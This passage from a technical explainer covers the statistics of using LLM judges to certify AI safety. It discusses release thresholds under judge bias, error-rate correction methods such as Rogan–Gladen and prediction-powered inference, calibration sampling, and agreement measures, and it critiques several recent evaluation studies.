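| Standard error (points) | Highest score that permits release, unbiased judge | Highest score, judge may read 0.4 points low |
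|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.50% | 1.10% |
| 0.1 | 1.83% | 1.43% |
| 0.03 | 1.95% | 1.55% |

Grading more responses moves the figures in the last column towards 1.6%, but the developer can get past 1.6% only by learning more about the judge.

Some metrologists set a single error figure in advance. Under one rule in the OIML guide, they accept an instrument if its measured error is within the permitted maximum, provided two standard errors are no more than a third of that maximum. For a harmful rate that must lie between 0% and 2%, the equivalent cap on the standard error is 0.17 percentage points. This cap is convenient because a laboratory can check it before testing anything. But a model that scored 1.99% would pass despite a nearly even chance that its true rate is over the limit, which is far too high a chance if a false release is 20 times as bad as a false hold.

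### From an error rate to the probability that the model is unsafe

The 5% in the example is the share of models exactly at the limit that would score 1.5% or less. The break-even rule instead needs the probability that a model which scored 1.5% is over the limit. OIML has separate names for similar quantities. The "global consumer's risk" is the probability that an item which fails the specification will be accepted, and the "specific consumer's risk" is the probability that a particular accepted item fails it.

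To get from the error rate to the probability, the developer needs a prior, meaning a view of the likely harmful rate before the test. Suppose earlier versions of the model suggest a rate of about 1%, give or take 0.5 points (one standard deviation). If the prior and the random error are both normal, the updated estimate is an average of the score and the prior expectation, each weighted by one over the square of its uncertainty:

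*updated estimate = (1.5/0.3² + 1/0.5²) ÷ (1/0.3² + 1/0.5²) = 1.37%*

The standard deviation of the updated estimate is the square root of one over the sum of the weights, or 0.26 points. The limit is about 2.5 standard deviations above the estimate, so the probability that the model is over the limit is 0.7%. The table gives this probability for other priors and for a judge whose scores are 0.4 points too low.

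| Rate expected before the test | Probability of being over 2%, unbiased judge | Probability, judge reads 0.4 points low |
|---|---|---|
| About 1%, give or take 0.5 points | 0.7% | 9% |
| No expectation either way | 4.8% | 37% |
| About 3%, give or take 0.5 points | 34% | 77% |

With a break-even probability of 4.8%, even if the judge is unbiased, a score of 1.5% supports release in the first row, is almost exactly at the threshold in the second, and supports holding the model in the third. If the judge's score is 0.4 points too low, the developer should hold the model in all three cases. The probability and the error rate are easy to confuse in the middle row because they are equal there.

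The choice of prior will often be contentious, since a developer has reasons to expect its own model to be safe and an outside assessor may not share them. The two sides can more easily agree on a test that limits the error rate, because it needs no prior. But they can't read that error rate as the probability that the model is unsafe.

### When more responses make the decision worse

Suppose a model's true rate is 2.3%, over the 2% limit, and the judge's corrected score is 0.6 percentage points too low without anyone knowing. With a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, the developer will typically get an estimate of about 1.7% and a 95% interval of 1.64% to 1.76%. The interval excludes the true rate, and the developer again confidently releases a model that is over the limit.

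A smaller test would have been safer because the judge is biased. If the developer uses the margins for an unbiased judge and the standard error is 0.3 points, it releases the model only if the score is 1.5% or less, so a false release happens about 25% of the time. With nine times as much data, the standard error falls to 0.1 points and the chance of a false release rises to 91%. With a hundred times as much data as in the smallest test, the standard error is 0.03 points and a false release is practically certain. With an unbiased judge, the chance of a false release would have been 0.4% in the smallest test and almost zero in the larger ones.

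This happens only when the bias is larger than the distance between the true rate and the limit. If a judge underestimates the rate by 0.6 percentage points and the limit is 2%, it happens when the true rate is between 2% and 2.6%. Above 2.6%, more data makes the correct decision more certain.

Shen and colleagues prove that correcting a judge's results with slightly wrong error rates also leaves a bias that no amount of data can remove. They show that in a small test, however, fixed error rates that are slightly wrong can work better than freshly estimated ones, because estimating the rates from a few labels adds random error. A rough figure for a judge's sensitivity may therefore be good enough for a pilot study of a few hundred responses but dangerous in a test of a million.

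A larger test does harm only if the developer treats the narrow interval as the whole error. If the developer had allowed for a bias of 0.6 percentage points, it would have required a score of 1.35% or less in the largest test, and so would have held the model back at 1.7%.

### A release test that allows for the judge's errors

The margins so far have taken the judge's error rates as known. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built a test for the usual situation, in which the evaluator has to estimate them from a small set of human labels. It works in four steps:

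1. The evaluator starts from the hypothesis that the model is unsafe, meaning that its true rate is at or above the limit. The model passes only if the evidence contradicts this hypothesis, so weak evidence leads to a hold.
2. People and the judge both label a small calibration set, and the judge alone labels a much larger set. The evaluator uses the calibration set to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate.
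3. The evaluator converts the limit into the raw score that this judge should give to a model exactly at the limit. By the raw-score equation, this adjusted limit is the false-positive rate plus J times the limit.
4. The evaluator subtracts a margin for random error to get a pass mark. The model passes if its raw score is below the pass mark.

The margin is 1.645 standard errors if the evaluator wants a false-release rate of 5%. The standard error is the square root of three terms added together:

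*A(1 − A)/N + L² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/h + (1 − L)² × FPR × (1 − FPR)/s*

Here L is the limit, A is the adjusted limit, FPR is the false-positive rate and N is the number of responses that only the judge graded. The calibration set contains *h* harmful and *s* harmless responses. The first term is the random error in the raw score, and the other two are the uncertainty about the judge.

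The main simulations in *Noisy but Valid* use a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose, with those settings, that people mark 18 of the 100 calibration responses as harmful. The judge flags 17 of those 18 and 4 of the 82 harmless ones, so its estimated sensitivity is 94.4% and its estimated false-positive rate is 4.9%. Subtracting a margin of 3.8 points from the adjusted limit of 27.3% gives a pass mark of 23.5%. If the judge flags 2,100 of the 10,000 other responses, the raw score is 21.0% and the model passes.

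The human labels and the judge's corrected score both give a harmful rate of 18%. The human labels alone would have led to a hold, because with only 100 labels the ordinary test at the same 5% level has a pass mark of 17.9%. Using the judge narrowed the margin and raised the pass mark to 23.5%, so the result passed. Nearly all of the remaining margin comes from the small calibration set, so an unlimited number of judge labels would raise the pass mark only to 23.6%.

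#### What the guarantee covers

Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of passing an unsafe model is at most 5% plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. The theorem doesn't give the size of this term, which depends on the number of harmful and harmless responses in the calibration set. Their description of the 5% as strictly controlled is therefore somewhat stronger than what they prove. They caution that the approximation may be less precise when the calibration set is extremely small or failures are rare, which is a serious limitation for safety work.

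The guarantee also limits only the share of unsafe models that pass, and the share of passing models that are unsafe can be much higher. Suppose that of every 100 models tested, 90 are unsafe, exactly at the limit, and 10 are safe, comfortably below it. If the test passes 5% of the unsafe models and 80% of the safe ones, it will pass 4.5 unsafe models and 8 safe ones on average, so 36% of the models that pass will be unsafe.

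An evaluator can choose a stricter level than 5%. At 0.1% the margin is 3.09 standard errors, which lowers the pass mark in the example to 20.2%, so the model no longer passes.

#### The experiments

Feng and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per setting, drawing new samples for each trial. They used simulated data and three public datasets. In two of the datasets, Jigsaw Toxic Comment and Hate Speech Offensive, small language models classified comments or tweets and the judge decided whether each classification was right. The third, SafeRLHF, contains responses from the model Alpaca-7B with human safety labels. The judges were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all far weaker than current ones.

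The false-release rate stayed around or below 5% in the experiments. In one set of simulations, the judge's sensitivity was fixed at 95% while its false-positive rate rose from 5% to about 75%. The test still didn't pass too many unsafe models, but it held back more and more safe ones. At a false-positive rate of about 50%, it performed no better than using the human labels alone, and sometimes worse.

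Prediction-powered inference usually held back fewer safe models than Feng and colleagues' test did, especially with poor judges. They accept this disadvantage because their method shows the evaluator how good the judge is. No practical method matched a version of their test that was given the judge's exact error rates.

In one reported false release, a classifier was wrong on 41% of the hate-speech tweets, although the limit was 30%. The calibration set had only 25 human labels, which gave an estimated sensitivity of 100% and false-positive rate of 53% for the judge. These estimates raised the pass mark to about 46%, so the classifier passed with a raw score of 44.7%. The error rate on the 25 human labels alone was 32%, which would have blocked the release.

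Feng and colleagues present this as an example of sarcasm and "systematic blindness" in the judge, but an unlucky calibration set looks like a better explanation. In their other examples with the same classifier and judge, the estimated false-positive rate was 0%, 8% and 16%. An evaluator could also have seen that the calibration was unreliable by calculating the corrected error rate. Because the raw score of 44.7% is lower than the 53% false-positive rate, the corrected rate would be −17%, which is impossible. Human labels are also subject to chance. In another of their examples, the 25 labels showed an error rate of only 12%, so the same bad classifier passed on those labels, but it failed the judge-assisted test.

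#### When the judge beats the human labels alone

With many judge labels and a reasonably large calibration set, the judge-assisted test holds back fewer safe models than the human labels alone if

*J² > [L² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/R + (1 − L)² × FPR × (1 − FPR)/(1 − R)] ÷ [R(1 − R)]*

where R is the model's true rate. Dividing the left side by the right gives the value of each human label when the evaluator also uses the judge. The table applies this to 100 human labels and unlimited judge labels.

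| Limit | True rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | 100 human labels plus the judge are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 95% | 5% | 202 labels |
| 25% | 15% | 85% | 5% | 97 labels |
| 25% | 15% | 85% | 15% | 45 labels |
| 5% | 3% | 95% | 5% | 49 labels |
| 5% | 3% | 95% | 1% | 195 labels |

If the judge is right 85% of the time on both kinds of response, this test is worse than using human labels alone. The same is true of a judge that is right 95% of the time when the limit is 5%, unless its false-positive rate is much lower than 5%. The formula slightly understates the judge's value, because the proof gives the human-only test a narrower margin than that test actually uses. But it is optimistic in the last two rows, where 100 labels would contain only about three harmful responses.

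### Screening, ranking and certifying

Screening for problems can tolerate the most error, at least in false alarms. If finding a harmful conversation does 100 times as much good as a needless review does harm, a flag is worth following up when it has more than a 1 in 101 chance of being right. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, Anthropic's self-assessment caught 78 of the 100 harmful ones and raised 999 false alarms.

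*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* scores such a screen by its "net benefit". This is the number of true finds minus the number of false alarms, with false alarms weighted by how bad each is compared with a missed harm, all divided by the number of cases. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the screen's net benefit before that division is 78 − 9.99, or about 68 finds. Reviewing every conversation would score 100 − 999, a large loss. If a missed harm is only 10 times as bad, the screen scores 78 − 99.9, and reviewing nothing would be better. The false alarms become tolerable at a ratio of about 13 to 1. Missed harms are harder to tolerate if no other check would find them.

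A screening judge can also leave difficult cases to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge searches the web if its uncertainty about whether an answer is correct is above a cut-off, and leaves the answer to a person if its uncertainty is still too high after the search. The cut-off is set using answers with known labels, with the aim of keeping the error rate among the judge's own verdicts below a level the user chooses. This suits screening because a person sees the doubtful cases. The judge's verdicts alone would not give a fair estimate of the percentage of correct answers in the whole set, because they leave out the hard cases.

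A ranking of model variants can tolerate a large bias if the bias is the same for every variant. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 gives variants with true rates of 1.5% and 2.0% expected raw scores of 6.2% and 6.6%. Both scores are more than three times the true rate, but the order is right. The order reverses if the judge's false-positive rate is half a percentage point higher for the better variant.

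Picking the wrong one of two nearly equal variants often does little harm. Publishing the difference between them is riskier. In Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, two models differed by 0.3 points in their true accuracy on mathematics questions, but one judge's raw scores put the weaker model 4.6 points ahead. Anyone who ranks models with a judge therefore needs evidence that its error rates are similar across those models. A developer that makes many such choices also has more chances to be misled.

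Certifying that a model is below a limit tolerates the least error, because any bias counts directly against the margin. The judge that ranked the two variants correctly is poorly suited to showing that the better one is under 2%. Its expected score for that variant is 6.2%, only 0.4 points below the score of a model exactly at the limit, and false alarms make up roughly three-quarters of both scores. To get a corrected estimate with a standard error of 0.3 points, the developer would need human labels on about 8,000 harmless responses to estimate the false-positive rate alone. With about 1,600 human labels, the developer could measure the harmful rate directly with the same precision, for roughly $8,000 instead of $40,000.

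## Measuring the judge's errors against human labels

The corrections and margins so far all depend on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the evaluator estimates from a calibration set. Checking the judge this way takes five steps:

1. Fix the judge model, its version, its prompt and the rule for missing verdicts.
2. Draw responses at random from the test that the judge is scoring.
3. Have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
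4. Settle disagreements among the people by a rule chosen beforehand.
5. Calculate sensitivity and specificity separately.

### Fixing the judge

One judge's error rates don't carry over to another. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four judge models read the same 300 randomly chosen conversations with the same prompt, and pairs of judges disagreed on 10% to 22% of them. An evaluator who checks one of these models against human labels and then switches to a cheaper one hasn't measured the new judge's error rates. The same problem can arise if a provider updates a model without changing its name.

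A new judge prompt also needs to be tested on fresh human labels. Arawjo (2026) points out in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that developers of systems built on LLM judges rarely use separate data to tune and test the judge. If someone adjusts a prompt until the judge matches 100 human labels, the judge will probably do better on those 100 responses than on new ones.

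A judge sometimes returns no verdict on a response, and the rule for counting these cases can matter as much as the judge's mistakes. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that answer from retrieved documents, used a judge to compare 6,920 responses with known unsafe answers. The judge returned an empty label for 5% of the responses, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* counted these as "false", or no match. If all of them had in fact matched, the true match rate would be 5 percentage points higher than the reported rate.

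Repeated runs can't replace the human labels. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, repeated runs made the judges more consistent but no more valid.

### Drawing the sample

A random sample contains few flagged responses, so an evaluator may prefer to label equal numbers of flagged and passed ones. This distorts the estimates of both error rates. The judge from the first section has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. It flagged 130 of 1,000 responses, 85 of them harmful, and passed 870, 15 of them harmful. If people label 100 flagged and 100 passed responses, they will find about 65 harmful ones in the flagged group and 2 in the passed group. The judge's sensitivity will seem to be 0.97 and its specificity 0.74.

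The evaluator can correct this by weighting each label by the number of responses it represents, 1.3 for a flagged response and 8.7 for a passed one. The estimates then return to 85% and 95% on average, but the sensitivity estimate depends on about two missed harms in the labeled sample. *MUSE* also used the judge's verdicts to choose its human-checked sample, and warns that the raw agreement does not represent all responses.

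*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-nano could recognise medical answers that were too confident for the evidence available. In a sample of 120 answers, the judge flagged 44% as unsafe, while a majority of the three physicians flagged only 6.7%. The sample was large enough to show the judge's false alarms but contained too few unsafe answers to measure its misses. If harmful responses are rare, the evaluator can look for more of them without using the judge.

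Afrasyab drew another sample of 72 answers, chosen by the kind of question and the instructions given to the model, without using the judge's labels. The judge caught all six answers that most of the physicians called unsafe, but its specificity was only 0.55. With only six such answers, its true sensitivity could be as low as 0.61. Seven of the eight answers that any physician called unsafe came from prompts that told the model to commit to a definite answer, so the sample is weak evidence of how often the judge misses unsafe answers to ordinary prompts.

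### Hiding the verdict and settling disagreements

People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay too close to it, even if the number is uninformative. Psychologists call this anchoring, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) traces the idea to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Seeing the judge's verdict could influence a human labeller in the same way. In the example of 1,000 responses, the judge makes 45 false alarms and misses 15 harms. If labellers defer to the judge on a third of these mistakes, its sensitivity will appear to be 91% and its specificity 97%.

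Software can encourage people to look at a judge's labels before forming their own. Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, tried an Anthropic tool that builds automated graders. It asked users to skim a file and say which of its labels were wrong, and later showed them totals and asked whether they would have scored any case differently. Husain objected mainly to the lack of context, but this process also shows people the machine's answer first. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used a better design, in which three raters saw neither the judge's scores nor which model had helped to produce the work.

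The rule for settling disagreements among human labelers can change the judge's measured sensitivity. In Afrasyab's sample, it was 1.00 when a majority of physicians had to label an answer unsafe, but 0.88 when one physician was enough. An evaluator who sees both figures before choosing a rule can choose the one that makes the judge look better.

Evaluators also need a rule for excluding labels. Afrasyab discarded one physician's labels for a set of 90 answers. The physician had called 87.8% of them unsafe, compared with 5.8% in another set, and had given almost identical reasons for 79 of the 90. The decision looks right, but without a rule an evaluator could also discard the labels of a careful rater who disagreed with the judge, and so understate the judge's error. Dropping difficult responses can have a similar effect. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health safety, excluded responses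 that an expert had rated neutral, and these were probably among the hardest for the judge as well.

### Calculating the two rates

A judge's false-negative rate is the share of harmful responses it misses, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses it flags. Dividing either error count by the whole sample instead makes the rate look smaller. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), experts checked a safety judge on 270 responses and found 10 false alarms and 26 missed harms. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, which are 10 and 26 divided by 270.

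The study reports that 94.4% of the judge's flags were correct, which lets us work out the remaining figures. About 195 responses were harmful and 75 were harmless, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. The study treats its attack success rates as lower bounds because the judge's misses outnumbered its false alarms. With these error rates, however, that is true only when more than about half of the responses are harmful. For a model that gives harmful responses less often than that, the measured attack success rate would be too high.

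### Why agreement misleads

If 30 of 1,000 responses are harmful, a judge that flags nothing agrees with people 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the human labelers would match if each kept their overall share of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. For the judge that flags nothing, chance agreement is also 97%, so kappa is 0. In *MHSafeEval*, the judge agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of responses, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

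Kappa changes with the share of harmful responses, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. The table uses the judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95.

| Harmful responses in the sample | Agreement | Kappa | Youden's index (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 94.0% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 3% | 94.7% | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 0.24 | 0.80 |

A low kappa may therefore mean only that harm is rare. Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge overestimates or underestimates the rate of harm. With 10% of responses harmful, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.63 and a specificity of 0.99 has the same kappa, 0.71, as the judge in the table, but its expected raw score is 7.2% rather than 13%.

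In an example from Collot and colleagues, the choice of measure changes which judge looks better. On a set of 1,000 responses with 8.3% violations, Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, while Judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. B has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and a higher kappa when calculated from the published counts (0.42 against 0.38). A has a higher Youden's J (0.61 against 0.49), so it would preserve more of a real difference between two models. If almost every response is harmless, though, B's lower false-positive rate gives a corrected estimate with slightly less random error. A safety report should therefore give both error rates, whatever single measure it uses to rank judges.

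A single kappa can also combine results from several tasks. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to people showing signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas on individual criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

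Conclusions drawn from raw scores can be wrong even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when a common version of kappa was between about 0.80 and 0.90, often described as "almost perfect" agreement. With yes-or-no labels, the risk fell as kappa rose but never disappeared.

### Separating judge bias from other causes

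When a judge and a person give different scores, the cause may be a general tendency to score high or low, a difficult question, or ordinary inconsistency. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built a statistical framework at the UK AI Security Institute to separate these causes. The institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that researchers can use the framework to check a judge (which it calls an "autograder") while using the judge's scores to compare models.

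The framework fits a Bayesian generalised linear model, a form of regression that gives a range of plausible values for each effect. For scores from 1 to 10, it assumes that every response has a position on a hidden continuous scale. Estimated boundaries divide that scale into the ten scores. The position is a sum:

*position = baseline + grader effect + effect of the model under test + item effect + grader-by-item effect*

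The grader effect measures how high or low a particular person or automated judge tends to score. The item effect shows which questions tend to receive high or low scores, and the grader-by-item effect shows whether a grader is unusually strict or lenient on particular questions. Another version puts people in one group and judges in another, then estimates each group's average and how much its members differ. It can therefore distinguish one strict person from a general gap between people and judges.

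Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data. In one example, two models answer four questions 25 times each. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that works with more than two raters, is below zero, which means the graders agree less than they would by chance. The regression shows that people consistently give higher scores than the judges do, and removing the grader effects raises alpha substantially.

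Suppose, for example, that a person scores four answers 7, 8, 7 and 8, and a judge scores them 4, 5, 4 and 5. Alpha for numerical scores is −0.58, although the two agree completely about which answers are better. Adding 3 to each of the judge's scores raises alpha to 1. Adding a constant would not correct the judge's scores if they had varied at random.

The grader effect alone isn't enough for a safety decision, because missed harms and false alarms can cancel out. This happens for the judge in the kappa table when 25% of responses are harmful. The grader-by-item effects could reveal those errors.

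Dubois and colleagues also describe a common rule that treats a difference between graders as negligible if it is at most about 0.18 in log-odds. At low rates, that is the difference between 2.0% and 2.4% harmful responses. A hidden bias of that size was enough to undermine the 2% release limit in the earlier example, so what counts as negligible should depend on the decision rather than on a general convention.

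### Judges that pass too much

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports the National University of Singapore study in which judges caught fewer than a quarter of wrong outputs. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged the feedback. People labelled all the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 person-hours for five of them. About 7.5% of the labelled feedback was wrong.

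Most of the judges accepted too much feedback as correct, but the largest error by a single judge came from rejecting too much. Its estimate was that 24.8% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus was wrong, compared with 7.2% based on the human labels, an error of 17.6 percentage points.

Combining the judges by majority vote only reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. Repairing formatting problems cut that share to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it, and the largest error fell to 2.8 points.

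The veto still caught only 30.9% of the wrong feedback, and it rejected 4.5% of the good feedback. At those rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel when about 6% of the feedback is wrong, which is close to the average in the study. If a model's feedback were wrong 30% of the time and the rates stayed the same, the veto would reject only about 12% of it. Letting any single judge veto feedback would not solve the problem, because all 14 judges missed the same 26% of the wrong feedback, and about 42% of the good feedback had at least one judge that failed to accept it.

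Jain and colleagues got better results by estimating the judges' error rates. Their regression applies the raw-score equation to all 196 pairs of judge and model. Its 42 unknowns are the error rate of each model's feedback and two error rates for each judge. They fit these to the judges' scores and to the human labels where these exist. Without human labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points, because lenient judges and good feedback produce similar scores. Labels for one model's feedback made it about as accurate as the veto, and labels for five reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

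The improvement from 2.8 to 1.2 is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the veto's figure is its worst error across six models, while the regression's is an average over tests that each held back one model. But the veto's figure may also be optimistic, since Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose the four-vote threshold. The regression assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model.

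### A test where safety scores diverged

A safety judge's errors can vary greatly between settings. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 customer-service conversations with AI voice agents. Human scores on the two safety metrics were 3.1 to 6.1 times the judges' scores in telecoms, but only 1.1 to 1.8 times in retail. People and judges gave similar scores in both settings for how efficiently the agent used its turns.

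Singh and colleagues interpret the gap as people recording more safety events than the judges did. Their main comparison uses one annotator, but two others also gave high safety scores in telecoms, so one unusual rater doesn't explain the gap. Some other metrics also had large gaps. In telecoms, the judges' scores for achieving the caller's goal despite speech-recognition errors were about 4 to 9 times the human scores. In retail, the judges and humans differed more on the error-rate metric than on the safety metrics.

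The human scores need checking as well. One annotator's average for "safety recall" in telecoms was 1.043, although recall is a proportion and cannot exceed 1. Sensitivity and specificity also can't be calculated from ratios of average scores, because those ratios don't show which conversations the judges got wrong.

### When people disagree

In *MUSE*, the judge agreed with people more (kappa 0.61) than two people agreed with each other (0.56). *SecRespond* (2026), a test of AI agents that respond to hacking incidents, reports much higher agreement (0.94) between its judges and a security expert. But the study used only one expert, so it's unclear whether another would have given the same scores.

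Even rare human labeling mistakes can make an accurate judge appear to miss many harmful responses. Suppose 30 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and people label all 30 correctly but also label 2% of the harmless ones harmful. The human labels would then include about 19 harmless responses among the 49 marked harmful. A perfect judge would pass those 19, so its measured sensitivity would be 30/49, or about 61%. A second person could label the 49 responses again without seeing the first labels, which would remove most of these mistakes with few extra labels.

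Other disagreements have no correct answer, because the instructions allow more than one reading. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when raters must answer yes or no in such cases. Across 11 rating tasks and eight language models, forcing a yes-or-no answer could lead an evaluator to choose a judge that performed as much as 30% worse than the best one. In a toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh with yes-or-no labels, but Mistral Small ranked first when the standard took account of every answer raters found reasonable.

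Suppose that 20% of responses are clearly harmful, 70% are clearly harmless and 10% could reasonably be either. If people call the borderline cases harmful and the judge calls them harmless, the judge's sensitivity is 67%, even though both would agree on which cases are borderline. Guerdan and colleagues prove that yes-or-no labels cannot show which cases are borderline, however many people give them. They recommend adding a "maybe" option, with instructions on when to use it, or letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. The evaluator can then report that 20% to 30% of responses are harmful, and the developer can decide how to treat the borderline ones.

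An evaluator with ordinary labels can still repeat the calculation under different rules. In Afrasyab's sample of 66 usable answers, 9.1% were unsafe by majority vote and 12.1% if one physician's objection was enough. The choice of rule would not matter with a limit of 15%, since both estimates are below it, but it would matter with a limit of 10%, which falls between them.

If the raters represent a larger group of experts, the standard error should also account for differences between them. Suppose three raters label the same 400 responses and find harmful rates of 6%, 8% and 10%. The average is 8%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points from the sampling of responses. The differences between raters add another 1.2 points (their standard deviation of 2, divided by the square root of three), for a combined standard error of about 1.8. This estimate is rough because there are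 only three raters, but labelling more responses would not bring the standard error below 1.2 points without adding raters.

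## Correcting the score, and how much human labelling that saves

An evaluator can correct a judge's score using human labels for some of the responses the judge graded. Suppose a judge grades 10,000 responses and flags 1,200 of them, for a raw score of 12%. Its sensitivity is 0.85 and its specificity is 0.95, so the true rate is 8.75%. The conventional 95% interval around the raw score is 12% ± 0.6 points, which excludes the true rate.

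The developer can afford 400 human labels. If people label 400 random responses and the developer ignores the judge, the estimate will average 8.75%, with a margin of ±2.8 points. Each margin here is 1.96 standard errors, which gives a 95% interval. A correction that uses 400 labels therefore saves labelling only if its margin is below 2.8 points.

### Rogan–Gladen: solving for the true rate

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It inverts the raw-score equation:

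*corrected rate = (raw score − false-positive rate) ÷ J*

The calculation has four steps:

1. People label a calibration set. Here it contains 200 harmful and 200 harmless responses.
2. The judge grades the same set. It flags 170 of the harmful responses and 10 of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 0.85, its false-positive rate is 0.05 and J is 0.80.
3. The evaluator subtracts the false-positive rate from the raw score, which leaves 7%.
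4. Dividing 7% by 0.80 gives 8.75%.

The method assumes the judge has the same two error rates on the calibration set as on the test, but the two can have different shares of harmful responses, as they do here.

Both error rates are estimates, and their random error carries over into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give its variance in large samples:

*variance = [F(1 − F)/N + (1 − R)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/s + R² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/h] ÷ J²*

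F is the raw score, R the true rate and N the number of responses that only the judge graded. The calibration set has *s* harmless and *h* harmful responses. In the example the standard error is 1.83 points, so the margin is ±3.6 points, which is wider than the margin we would get by ignoring the judge.

| Source of random error | Its standard error (points) | Effect of a one-point error on the corrected rate | Share of the variance |
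|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.32 | 1.25 points | 5% |
| Specificity | 1.54 | 1.14 points | 93% |
| Sensitivity | 2.52 | 0.11 points | 2% |

Because about 91% of the responses are harmless, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity, even though the evaluator knows it more precisely than the sensitivity. Knowing both error rates exactly would shrink the margin from ±3.6 points to ±0.8.

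### An interval for small calibration sets

With few labels, an estimated error rate can be 0% or 100%, and the variance formula then treats it as certain. Lee and colleagues therefore add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the judge's results for each class before calculating its error rates. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%. For the example, this gives an interval of 4.4% to 11.9%.

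They tested the interval on accuracy scores, simulating a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Each simulation had 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, and they ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true accuracies. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at all 21. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled.

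Lee and colleagues also estimate how many labels a given precision requires. In their example, the same judge marks 30% of answers as correct, and they say that about 200 calibration labels, split equally between right and wrong answers, will give an interval 0.1 wide. This looks optimistic, because their published formula gives a width of about 0.13 for 200 labels, and reaching 0.1 would take about 360.

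The example is also unusually favourable. The judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and marked 30% of all answers as correct, which is what it would do if every answer were wrong. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and cutting the interval off at zero removes more than half of it. If the judge had marked 50% of answers as correct, the interval from 200 labels would be about 0.21 wide, and narrowing it to 0.1 would take nearly 900 labels.

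### Which responses to label

Because specificity matters so much here, an equal split wastes labels on harmful responses. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten labels per class, followed by an allocation that approximately minimises the width of the interval. With harmful responses as the positives, their rule is:

*harmless labels ÷ harmful labels ≈ (1/F − 1) × √(false-positive rate ÷ miss rate)*

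In the example, the ratio is about 4.2, which means 324 harmless and 76 harmful responses. The margin falls from ±3.6 to ±3.0 with the same number of labels.

But nobody knows which responses are harmful until someone labels them. At a true rate of 8.75%, people would have to label about 870 random responses to find 76 harmful ones, and about 2,300 to find 200. The equal split needs only 400 labels if the developer already has enough harmful examples, perhaps from testing earlier models.

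Labelling 400 random responses avoids this problem. The sample would contain about 35 harmful and 365 harmless responses, and Rogan–Gladen would again have a margin of about ±3.0, still slightly wider than the ±2.8 from the human labels alone.

### Prediction-powered inference: subtracting the judge's net error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It estimates how far the judge's score is from the human score on a random sample and subtracts the difference:

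*corrected rate = raw score on the large set − (judge's rate on the labelled sample − human rate on the labelled sample)*

In a typical random sample of 400, the judge flags 48 responses (12%) and people find 35 harmful (8.75%). The judge's rate is therefore 3.25 points too high. Subtracting this from the raw score of 12% gives a corrected score of 8.75%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance as:

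*variance = F(1 − F)/N + (D − B²)/n*

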